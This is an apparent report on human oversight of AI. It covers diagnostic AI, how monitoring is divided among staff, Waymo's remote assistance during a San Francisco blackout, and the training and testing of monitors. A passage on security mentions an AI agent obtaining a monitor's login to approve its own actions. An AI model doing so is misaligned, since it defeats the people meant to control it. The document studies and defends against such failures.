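The Swedish radiologists were highly skilled at the task the AI helped them with. A harder case is software that is much better than the physician who reviews it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. It reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

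Suppose a physician reviews 100 of the emergency cases, and her errors are unrelated to the system's. She would correctly diagnose about 9 of the 20 cases the system got wrong, but misdiagnose about 42 of the 80 it got right. If she always replaced the system's answer with her own, accuracy would drop from 80% to 47%.

She could still help by overruling it selectively. If she corrected three of the nine errors and wrongly overruled two of the 42 right answers, accuracy would rise to 81%. That is a small gain for a lot of work, and the real gain could be smaller because the system's hard cases are often hard for her too.

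This is a strong argument against asking a generalist to repeat the diagnosis and then choose between the two answers. She might delay treatment, order needless tests or reject a correct diagnosis. She probably wouldn't qualify to review these cases under the radiologists' rule that a user should be able to do the work without AI.

The argument for the physician's review is that real patients differ from simulated cases. The system receives what someone has typed or measured, and in a real emergency department some of this is wrong. A blood sample may belong to another patient, or a confused man may say he takes no medicines while his daughter has a bag full of them. The physician can examine him, call the daughter and repeat the blood test. Her lower score on simulated cases is weak evidence of how well she does this.

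The right care depends on the patient as well as the diagnosis. Two patients with the same cancer may want different treatments, and a frail patient may reasonably refuse a test that would be routine for someone younger. A physician can notice that a recommended drug would be dangerous for a particular patient, even if she would never have thought of the diagnosis herself.

Her review should therefore concentrate on whether the facts are right, whether the proposed treatment is safe and what the patient wants. If she still disagrees with the diagnosis, she can order a test that would distinguish between her diagnosis and the system's, or call a specialist if the patient can't wait for the result. She should overrule the system on her own judgment only as a last resort, or to stop something that could cause immediate harm.

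A hospital can check whether physician oversight of a diagnostic system works for its own patients. In a sample of cases, physicians could write down their diagnosis before seeing the system's, then record any change they make and why. Someone who had not treated the patients could compare both diagnoses with the final one a few months later. If overriding the system usually made the diagnosis less accurate in some group of cases, such as chest pain, the hospital could require generalists to get a specialist's agreement before overriding it in those cases.

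## How should monitoring be divided among operators, engineers, suppliers and outside bodies?

The person who uses an AI system's output should be able to reject it, but should not be held responsible for faults that only someone else could see or fix. Most organisations therefore need an operator or clinician to oversee the system in real time, an engineer to look for systemic faults using records from many cases, and an outside body that can demand evidence. They also need enough of these people to handle several problems at once, because even a well-qualified monitor can deal with only one at a time.

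### Five ways to organise the work

Suppose a utility uses AI software at 20 sites to warn when transformers overheat, and an update makes the software underestimate the temperatures of older transformers.

An operator at one site may notice that a thermometer disagrees with the software. She can ignore the software at once, but can't tell whether the error is a one-off. An engineer on the same shift could search the logs and might suspect a software update. Filling one position around the clock takes five or six people, so putting an engineer on every shift at 20 sites would mean hiring 100 to 120 engineers. Nuclear plants accepted this kind of expense when they added shift technical advisors.

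A central team would need only 10 to 12 people to keep two engineers on duty, and it would see the same discrepancy at several sites. But it might not know that one site's cooling fans are out for repair. The supplier knows what the update changed and may have heard from other customers, but it has a commercial reason to look for the fault elsewhere. An outside auditor might discover that nobody had tested the update, but not until months later, when the finding could only help prevent future faults.

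| Who monitors | Knowledge of the process | Knowledge of the model | Access to data | Authority to stop the system | Independence from production pressure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on duty | High | Low | Live, one site | Immediate | Low | Low |
| Engineer on the shift | Fairly high | Fairly high | Live data and logs, one site | Only if the company grants it | Low to moderate | Very high |
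| Central team | Moderate | Fairly high | Many sites | Often through the operator | Moderate | Moderate |
| Supplier | Low | High | Many customers, if contracts allow | Can withdraw a version | Low | Usually part of the contract |
| Outside body | Varies | Varies | What it can demand, usually afterwards | Regulators have it; private auditors rarely do | High | Moderate |

A company with many sites will probably get the best value for money by dividing monitoring between the operator and a central team, unless the company can't easily do without the AI.

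The central team needs some protection from production pressure, since it works for the same company as the operators. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A simple precaution is to have the team report to the head of safety instead of the head of operations.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and of the company behind it.

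One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but other people had designed the automation and decided how much manual flying the pilots would practise.

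Responsibility for the fatal Uber crash in Tempe is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame for watching television at the wheel, but she had no say in the software's braking delay or in Uber's decision to remove the second operator.

A company can still hold careless staff responsible under this approach if it settles beforehand who could prevent each serious failure, what evidence they would have and how long they would have to act. If the only safeguard is an operator who has 30 seconds to act and sees only the AI's recommendation, the manager who approved that procedure should answer for the result. Adding an engineer to the shift doesn't solve the problem unless she can take the software out of service, because otherwise she too could be blamed for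 a failure she had little power to prevent.

### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

After reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, point to the official who approves each output, and never seriously ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green wanted agencies to justify the algorithm first, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to let the public review their case.

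His argument fits some systems better than others. If an algorithm wrongly predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and officials keep him in prison, nobody finds out that it was wrong. But a grid operator can compare a forecast with actual demand within hours. People can also catch errors when they have independent evidence, as the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment did for about two thirds of the software's errors.

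Defenders of human oversight can also reply that removing the reviewer from a flawed system already in use would leave it with one less safeguard. That is true, but it doesn't answer Green's main demand for evidence before anyone adopts the system.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues took a more constructive approach in 2024 by setting out what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system effectively:

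- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. An assistant who can only send advice that the software may reject has limited power.
- Epistemic access: she can find out what is happening and what her intervention would do. An operator who sees a switching plan without the line flows lacks this.
- Self-control: she can carry out her own decisions, which is hard when she is exhausted or distracted.
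- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A supplier's employee who loses a bonus whenever she suspends the product may not.

Gaube and colleagues build on this work with more practical questions. They ask whether monitors have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they have the authority, skill and willingness to act. They also ask whether intervening is feasible, given the effort, cost and time required.

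This is a good answer to the claim that human oversight is always a fiction, because it separates arrangements that could work from those that can't. It doesn't fully answer Green, because the conditions have no pass mark and a company could easily declare that its staff meet all of them. The company would still have to measure how often its staff catch real or planted errors.

### How many vehicles can one assistant handle?

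Having enough time is part of being able to act. In February 2026, Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for about every 43 vehicles. Waymo has not disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help, so the request rate in this example is an assumption. If each vehicle makes one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the assistant is busy for

43 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 36% of the time.

This looks comfortable. But if all 43 vehicles call at once, she has to answer 42 of them before she reaches the last, which takes 21 minutes. Smaller groups of vehicles shorten the wait but leave her with little to do on ordinary days:

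| Vehicles per assistant | Share of time busy | Wait for the last vehicle if all call at once |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 36% | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 17% | 9.5 minutes |
| 10 | 8% | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1 minute |

A California bill, SB 1246, proposed one assistant for every three vehicles in driverless passenger services, the ratio in the bottom row, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles would then need 1,000 assistants on duty instead of 70. At the assumed rate, they would spend over 97% of their shifts waiting, and people who wait that long tend to stop paying attention.

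The assumed rate could easily be wrong. According to Gizmodo, the chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said in 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time. At that rate, 43 cars would keep 0.9 to 1.7 assistants fully occupied. Waymo's rate today may be far lower. The company told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time.

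Waymo's assistants also work from a shared pool, so any assistant who is free can help a car in Phoenix. This works well for chance peaks, when a few more cars than usual need help, but much less well when one event causes hundreds of cars to request the same help.

### The San Francisco power cut

Such an event happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some lights went dark as early as noon, but that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

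Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure seems to count stops rather than vehicles.

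According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

The power cut confirms that simultaneous requests can overwhelm remote assistance, but it doesn't confirm that the last car would wait 21 minutes. Waymo's figures suggest that the example leaves something out. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. Even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 assistants could do in 50 minutes. The requests must therefore have come almost all at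 once, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or reached only some of the assistants. All three are plausible, the last because Waymo sends each request only to someone certified for that type.

Answers may well take longer in an unfamiliar emergency. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, points out that a person intervening needs time to leave her previous task, understand the situation and make a plan. If each answer took 90 seconds, the last of 43 cars would wait 63 minutes. He also notes that the more readily a company programs its cars to ask for help as a precaution, the more extra staff it may suddenly need.

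Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo could train other employees as a reserve, but reducing how often the cars request confirmation may help more. If only 4 of the 43 cars needed an answer, the last would wait a minute and a half. Waymo has since built a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. This removes a human check at some dark junctions, so the company should later review a sample of the crossings made without one.

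More assistants would not have completely solved the problem, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, warned that such a jam may be hard to clear if assistants treat each vehicle separately. Someone has to look at the whole street and decide which car moves first.

Someone also has to decide when to withdraw the fleet. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the city's supervisors that the company had not paused the service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. This protocol makes sense for one rider, but it kept cars on streets that the city was trying to clear. An assistant answering single questions could not have made the decision to pause the service. For crises like this, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a mode called "human-in-command", in which people set the AI's goals and limits and decide when to escalate. At Waymo,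 this would mean an incident manager who can suspend service in a district without asking anyone responsible for revenue.

The power to stop a system is useful only if stopping is safe. In San Francisco, the stopped cars were the problem, so the incident manager would also have needed a way to park or tow them.

Outside bodies had trouble getting the facts. Waymo first claimed that its data on stops were confidential, then disclosed them to the commission at the end of January. At a hearing in March, the company declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. An auditor needs the power to require such records in order to judge whether a company had enough staff.

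### When a small organisation can't hire specialists

A hospital with 80 beds or a utility serving one town can't employ a data scientist for every AI tool, let alone have one on call at night. Its realistic choices are to share specialists with other organizations, buy monitoring from the supplier, or not deploy the system.

It is usually best for operators to share monitoring specialists. Many small American hospitals already hire outside medical physicists to test their scanners, and many town-owned utilities buy power together through joint agencies. Either arrangement could include AI monitoring. If 25 hospitals shared three full-time specialists, each hospital would get nearly five hours a week. That is enough time to review error rates and investigate a change, though not to answer an urgent question at 3 am. The team would also notice when the same fault appeared at several hospitals,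 which a specialist at a single hospital could not.

Each member hospital still needs someone on site who can switch the tool off and report local changes, such as a new scanner. The shared team also needs a plan for a bad update that reaches all 25 hospitals at once, because one team would then face a surge like the one Waymo's assistants faced. The simplest plan is to let every hospital return to the previous version without waiting for advice.

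A supplier contract is cheaper to arrange, and the supplier knows the model best. The contract should at least require the supplier to:

- announce updates in advance and keep the previous version available
- give the customer complete logs in a form that another specialist can analyse
- report faults that other customers have found
- state how quickly it will respond when many customers call at once
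- accept that the customer may suspend the tool without a penalty.

The fourth item is easy to forget. A supplier that usually answers within ten minutes may take hours after a faulty update. The contract also does not remove the customer's own duties, such as those under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act once it applies, or the need for a clinical safety officer's approval in England.

A small organisation should not deploy an AI tool yet if nobody would notice the tool getting slowly worse, or if the service couldn't continue without it. Waiting means forgoing real benefits, since a hospital with no radiologist at night may have more to gain from software that detects bleeds than a large teaching hospital does. The choice is easier for a small utility. It could use an AI forecast, because it can fall back on last week's figures, and leave automatic switching to companies that can supervise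 it.

### What automated alarms can take over

Software is better than people at watching for simple signs of trouble, partly because people get bored. An alarm can detect that a data feed has stopped, that an output is physically impossible or conflicts with a separate sensor's reading, or that the AI is suddenly flagging twice as many scans as usual.

Waymo now has alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. An alert for sudden increases in requests of any kind would also be easy to set. At the rate assumed above, a fleet of 3,000 cars would make about 50 requests a minute. If the requests were independent, an alarm set at 90 a minute would go off by chance less than once a year. A real company would need different limits for rush hour and the middle of the night. It could also track the cause of the requests, such as the number of dark traffic lights. In San Francisco,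 lights were going dark five hours before the surge, so counting them might have given Waymo time to call in more staff.

Alarms can't distinguish wrong outputs from ones that are merely unusual, and they miss errors nobody thought to look for. They can also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's did before the 2003 blackout. A common remedy is for the alarm software to send a signal every minute to a separate computer, which alerts the operator if the signal stops.

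The deployer should name an engineer who sets the alarm limits, tests the alarms regularly and is responsible for any that fail to go off. The supplier should be responsible for any built-in alarm that doesn't work as described. The operator should be responsible only for how she responds to the alarms she receives.

### Who leads and who steps in

A backup should start from independent evidence, such as separate instruments, the original scan or a phone call to the site. Real-time oversight needs three leads, because the operator can't also repair the software or manage a citywide emergency:

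| Layer of oversight | Lead | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: individual outputs | Operator or clinician on duty; for driverless vehicles, a remote assistant certified for that type of request | A second qualified person who checks independent evidence |
| Real-time: data feeds, alarms and software faults | The deployer's engineer, on shift or on call | The supplier's engineer on call |
| Real-time: emergencies that affect many vehicles or sites | Incident manager who can suspend the service | A deputy with the same authority and a trained reserve of staff |
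| Systemic | An engineer, medical physicist or clinical informatician, with a data scientist | A shared regional team, using the supplier's data but reaching its own conclusions |
| Compliance | Regulator, or an outside auditor with a right to the records | The deployer's compliance staff, who report to the board and not to operations |

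## What should monitors be taught, and how can their competence be tested?

Monitors need practice at catching an AI system's errors, because seeing the system fail prepares them much better than being warned that it can. Employers can test monitors by planting faults in a simulator or in archived cases. They also have to count how often a monitor rejects correct output, since someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

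### Warnings and experience

Some of the best evidence comes from Berlin, where researchers had people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper gave some participants false diagnoses during training and only told others that the aid might fail. Those who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that these participants did not check the life-support system more often while the aid was silent.

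Bahner and colleagues then tested training that included missed alarms. They taught 24 engineering students to find faults by hand and warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses.

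When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure what the others had learned in training. In a real control room, that first failure could destroy a transformer.

The practice did not help with a different kind of error. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Training therefore has to cover each way the system can fail, and people have to practise interpreting the evidence as well as looking it up. The groups were small, and because the test came straight after the training, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

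It is also unclear how long people stay alert after a failure in everyday work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that a made-up citation had prompted more careful checking, but the interviews did not show whether such alertness lasts. In the experiment that followed, 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They readily noticed visible failures but often missed hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Monitors therefore need to practise on faults that trigger no alarm, and employers should test them again some time after training.

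Too much practice with AI failures may also lead monitors to reject good advice. In an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set an AI system's error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% and found that people used it less when they saw more errors (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). Trainers should tell monitors how often the real system is wrong and include plenty of cases in which it is right.

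The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The Berlin results fit this conclusion, since practice made one kind of error much rarer but did not eliminate it.

### Courses on AI

Doctors who have taken a general course on AI can still be misled by its errors. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that included critical evaluation of AI output. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the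 others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, even though only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because all the physicians had taken the course, nobody knows how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

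*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, gives a more optimistic figure. It credits an AI literacy course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, but this seems to misread the trial. According to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 participants had trained before the researchers divided them into groups. The trial's registry entry, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), describes a test of access to ChatGPT-4o on top of standard resources. The gain would then come from the AI rather than the course.

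Higher scores on an AI literacy questionnaire don't guarantee better judgment either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 for AI literacy, compared with 51.4 in a control group. The two groups scored almost the same for recognising AI persuasion (5.53 and 5.42). Recognising persuasion is a different task from spotting a faulty transformer warning, but an employer who relies on such a questionnaire could also mistake a higher score for better judgment.

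### Teaching a system's weaknesses

Lessons about where a particular system fails are more promising. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI system's help. Some first worked through examples and learned after each one whether they and the AI had been right. They also saw a description of similar images and advice on whether to rely on the AI for them. This group was 82.6% accurate, compared with 77.2% for people who had no lessons. A simpler course of examples and feedback reached 80.4%, but that gain could be due to chance.

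Similar lessons had no effect on accuracy when people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may realise the AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. They asked 20 people to predict when the model would fail, before and after teaching them its weaknesses. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations).

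This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the study had no control group and participants saw the same questions twice. They also got worse in four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, for instance, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit. A lesson on a known failure should therefore include similar-looking cases that the AI gets right.

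### Explanations and warnings on the screen

Explanations are a poor substitute for this training. According to the Radiological Society of North America, when an AI system's advice was wrong, physicians were right only 23.6% of the time if the system explained that particular result, for example by highlighting part of the image, and 26.1% of the time if it gave a more general explanation. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a language model gave its reasoning step by step, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Monitors should therefore practise with the explanation format they will see at work.

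Warnings about individual cases may do more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training consulted advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such lights should supplement training, and monitors need to practise with cases in which the light is wrong.

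### A syllabus for each layer of oversight

The subjects are the same for all three layers, but the people in each layer need different skills:

| Subject | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight | Teach once or practise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process | Do the task without the AI | Know how sites, equipment or patients differ | Know what harm a failure could do | Practise for real-time oversight; otherwise teach once and update |
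| Limits and known failures | Recognise typical errors in single outputs | Find new errors in pooled records | Know which uses are approved | Teach for each version, then practise recognising errors |
| Uncertainty | Know what a score means and when to doubt it | Check whether scores match results | Judge whether the evidence supports the supplier's claims | Teach the concept once; practise applying it |
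| Independent checks | Find evidence that the AI did not use | Obtain correct answers for a sample of cases | Compare reports with original records | Practise |
| Stopping and running without the AI | Stop it and continue by hand | Withdraw it or restore an earlier version | Know when to demand a suspension | Practise regularly; teach compliance staff once |
| Reporting | Record an error before the shift ends | Spot a pattern and warn other sites | Know the deadlines and whom to inform | Teach once, with an occasional drill |

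The lesson on uncertainty could start with a count. If CT software gives 100 scans a score of 0.8 for a bleed, about 80 of them should show one. If only 60 do, its scores are too high. Checking this is the data scientist's job. A radiologist can learn the idea in ten minutes, but needs many cases with feedback to judge when a particular patient makes the score unreliable.

New monitors also need to learn that overseeing a task is different from redoing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. They later proposed focusing on tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with unusual answers, zero points or full points. This is sensible when there are too many outputs to redo, but monitors should also check a few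 random cases to catch errors they don't expect.

An independent check can fail if the monitor starts from the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Where time allows, monitors should practise writing down their own judgment first and then looking for evidence against the AI's. In a control room, that evidence should come from a separate sensor.

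Monitors can learn to press the stop button in a minute, but running the process afterwards is hard because people lose manual skills they don't use. An exercise should therefore continue until the operator has kept the grid stable by hand for, say, an hour. It could also include a manager who wants to keep the software running. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding doesn't harm anyone's career where employers measure how fast people work. Managers need to learn this as much as monitors do.

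### Planted faults and the number of trials

An examiner can test an operator in a simulator where the AI recommends a switching plan based on readings from a stuck sensor. The examiner records whether she notices the problem, how long she takes and what she does next. Noticing it after the deadline for acting counts as a miss. Hospitals can test staff with real errors by using archived scans that have confirmed diagnoses and the software's original output.

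A handful of trials proves very little. Suppose that an operator catches only 90% of faults. Her chance of catching 29 in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%.

If she catches 29 out of 29, the employer can therefore say with 95% confidence that her detection rate is at least 90%. A test that allows one miss needs 46 trials, because someone with a 90% rate would miss at most one of 46 only 4.8% of the time. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, she would have to catch 59 out of 59.

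Strict tests also fail good people:

| Detection rate to support | Misses allowed | Planted faults | Chance that someone who catches 99% will pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 1 | 46 | 92% |
| 95% | 0 | 59 | 55% |

The 46-trial test is fairer than the 29-trial test, but the employer has to choose it in advance. If the employer starts with 29 trials and extends the test to 46 only for people who miss one, someone with a 90% detection rate will pass about 7% of the time instead of less than 5%.

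These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the faults that occur at work. Twenty-nine versions of the same stuck-sensor fault would test only one skill. At 20 minutes per fault, 29 simulator trials take almost ten hours, so a utility might spread them over a year. It could also pool the results of a whole team, but a good average could hide one operator who misses half of the faults.

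### Why false alarms count

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that oversee other AI systems, uses signal detection theory to separate two reasons why an overseer might catch more errors. She may be better at telling wrong output from correct output, or she may simply reject more of everything. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

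where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

One candidate might catch 90% of faults and reject 5% of correct outputs, while another catches 98% but rejects 19%. Both have a *d′* of about 2.9, so they are equally good at telling faults from correct output. In a shift with 499 correct outputs, the second would make about 95 needless overrides, compared with 25 for the first. She could still be the better choice if a missed fault would be catastrophic.

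The test must therefore include enough correct outputs to measure how often the monitor rejects them. To show with 95% confidence that they reject no more than 5%, a monitor must accept 59 correct outputs without a false alarm. For a limit of 2%, they must accept 149. A radiology test with 29 errors and 149 correct outputs would take about three hours at a minute per case. In a simulator, examiners can run long stretches of normal operation between faults and count every unnecessary intervention.

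### Tests and ordinary shifts

In that radiology test, one output in six is wrong. On an ordinary shift the rate might be one in 500, and nobody has told the radiologist to look for errors. People look harder when they expect faults, so passing the test shows that she can catch errors when she is alert, but she will probably catch a smaller share of them at 4 am.

Employers can narrow this gap by varying the number of faults and holding some sessions without any. They can also plant test cases in ordinary work. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A hospital could add archived scans to a radiologist's list, as long as the system identifies them as tests before anyone acts on the report. Utilities should keep planted faults in the simulator, because a false reading in a live control room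 could hide a real emergency.

### What override rates can show

Between tests, employers can track how often monitors override the AI. This costs little, but the override rate is easy to misread. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was wrong in 25% of trials and people overrode it in 30.5%. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. People caught only 39% of the AI's errors and rejected 28% of its correct answers. A supervisor who saw only the error and override rates might wrongly conclude that people were suitably sceptical. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI, but did not help them tell its correct answers from its errors.

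A low override rate can mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A high rate is also ambiguous. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the radiologist Langlotz says physicians override about half of the rule-based warnings in electronic medical records, such as those about drug interactions. Many of these warnings may be useless, or physicians may have stopped reading them.

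To tell the difference, someone has to compare overrides and acceptances with the correct answers. Overrides are few enough to review individually, but missed errors are much harder to find. If one output in 500 is wrong and the monitor catches 70% of errors, a reviewer would have to recheck about 1,600 accepted outputs, on average, to find one error the monitor missed.

The override rate is most useful as a prompt to investigate. If it falls from 3% to 1% in the month after managers set a new speed target, and the AI has not changed, monitors have probably stopped checking carefully. Managers should not set a target for the override rate, because monitors could meet it without looking at the outputs.

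### When monitors need retraining

Monitors should be retrained when a model update changes the system's typical errors. In one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5-turbo got wrong at least a third of the time, but only one that GPT-4o did. Before an update, the deployer can run the old and new versions on the same archived cases. If both make the same errors, a short notice is enough. If the errors differ, monitors should practise on the new ones before the update goes live.

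Monitors who move to a new site need training on what is different there, such as older transformers or another make of scanner. They also need to know whom to call and how to stop the system locally.

Someone can come to work every day and still not have done the task by hand for a year, so employers should record when each monitor last worked without the AI. None of these training experiments establishes how long a monitor can safely go without manual work, so a company could test staff after one, three and six months to see when their performance drops. A yearly practical test like Germany's for the helpers of technical supervisors would be a sensible minimum. Monitors who miss a fault, in a test or at work, should get extra practice at once.

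### Fitness for duty and vetting

A monitor who passes every test may still be unfit for a particular shift. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that fatigue or intoxication can impair a monitor's ability to do the job. Employers can limit working hours, ask about fitness at each handover and let staff withdraw without losing pay. Drug and alcohol tests, which Aurora already requires for its remote assistants, can detect some impairment but not exhaustion.

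Ditz and colleagues, some of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, also warn that human oversight gives attackers a new target. A monitor can often stop an AI system or change its output, so criminals or a hostile state might steal her password, bribe her, threaten her or get one of their own people hired. A poorly secured AI agent might obtain her login details and approve its own actions. The researchers identified these risks by systematically analysing how an attack could work, so their findings do not show how often such attacks happen.

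Background checks help most against hostile recruits. Employers should confirm a candidate's identity, qualifications and past jobs, and look for relevant convictions and conflicts of interest. Checks should be stricter for jobs with more power, because someone who can disconnect transformers could do much more damage than someone who reviews last month's forecasts. But a clean record is little help in predicting whether a monitor will later fall for a fake email or give in to a threat. To address these risks, Ditz and colleagues recommend simulated phishing, role-play and a secure way to report threats and bribes.

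Employers should also limit what one person can do alone. A single monitor should be able to stop the AI immediately when stopping it is safe, but switching off an alarm or loosening a safety limit should require a second person. Neither person should be able to alter the log.

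## Does monitoring AI need a licence of its own?

Grid operators, controllers and clinicians who oversee AI in real time probably don't need a separate AI licence. They already hold credentials for the underlying work, and a general AI exam couldn't show that they can catch the errors of the particular system they use. An endorsement for that system could show this if they had to catch planted faults to earn it. The case for a new credential is stronger for auditors and other specialists who have no common qualification.

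### Four routes

| Route | Who judges the monitor | What she has to show | Effect of a software update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave licences unchanged | Employer | Whatever the employer asks | Employer decides | Standards vary widely |
| Add an endorsement for each AI system | Licensing authority or an examiner it approves | That she catches this system's errors and can work without it | Can trigger retraining or a new test | Expensive if there are many systems or updates |
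| Rely on engineering credentials | State board or professional body | Education, experience and judgment in a branch of engineering | None | May include nothing about machine learning |
| Create an AI monitoring profession | New professional body | General knowledge of AI and oversight | None until the syllabus changes | Little knowledge of the grid, road or patient |

Relying on employers to train the people who monitor AI is the cheapest option, and it works well for a tool whose mistakes are easy to spot and correct. It works less well when a mistake could hurt people outside the company, because the employer pays for all of the training but bears only part of the harm.

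### How pilots qualify for a particular aircraft

Aviation has the best-developed model for endorsements. In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating as well as an ordinary licence to command a large aircraft or a jet. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) defines a type rating as a "one-time, permanent endorsement" on the pilot's certificate. The pilot earns it by completing training and passing a practical test for that type of aircraft.

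When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, pilots who already fly it may need "differences training". A board of FAA specialists compares the new version with an older one and sets a minimum level of training, from A to E. The examples from a grid control room are invented:

| Level | What pilots do | Comparable change to grid software |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read a bulletin or revised manual page | An existing display moves to another part of the screen |
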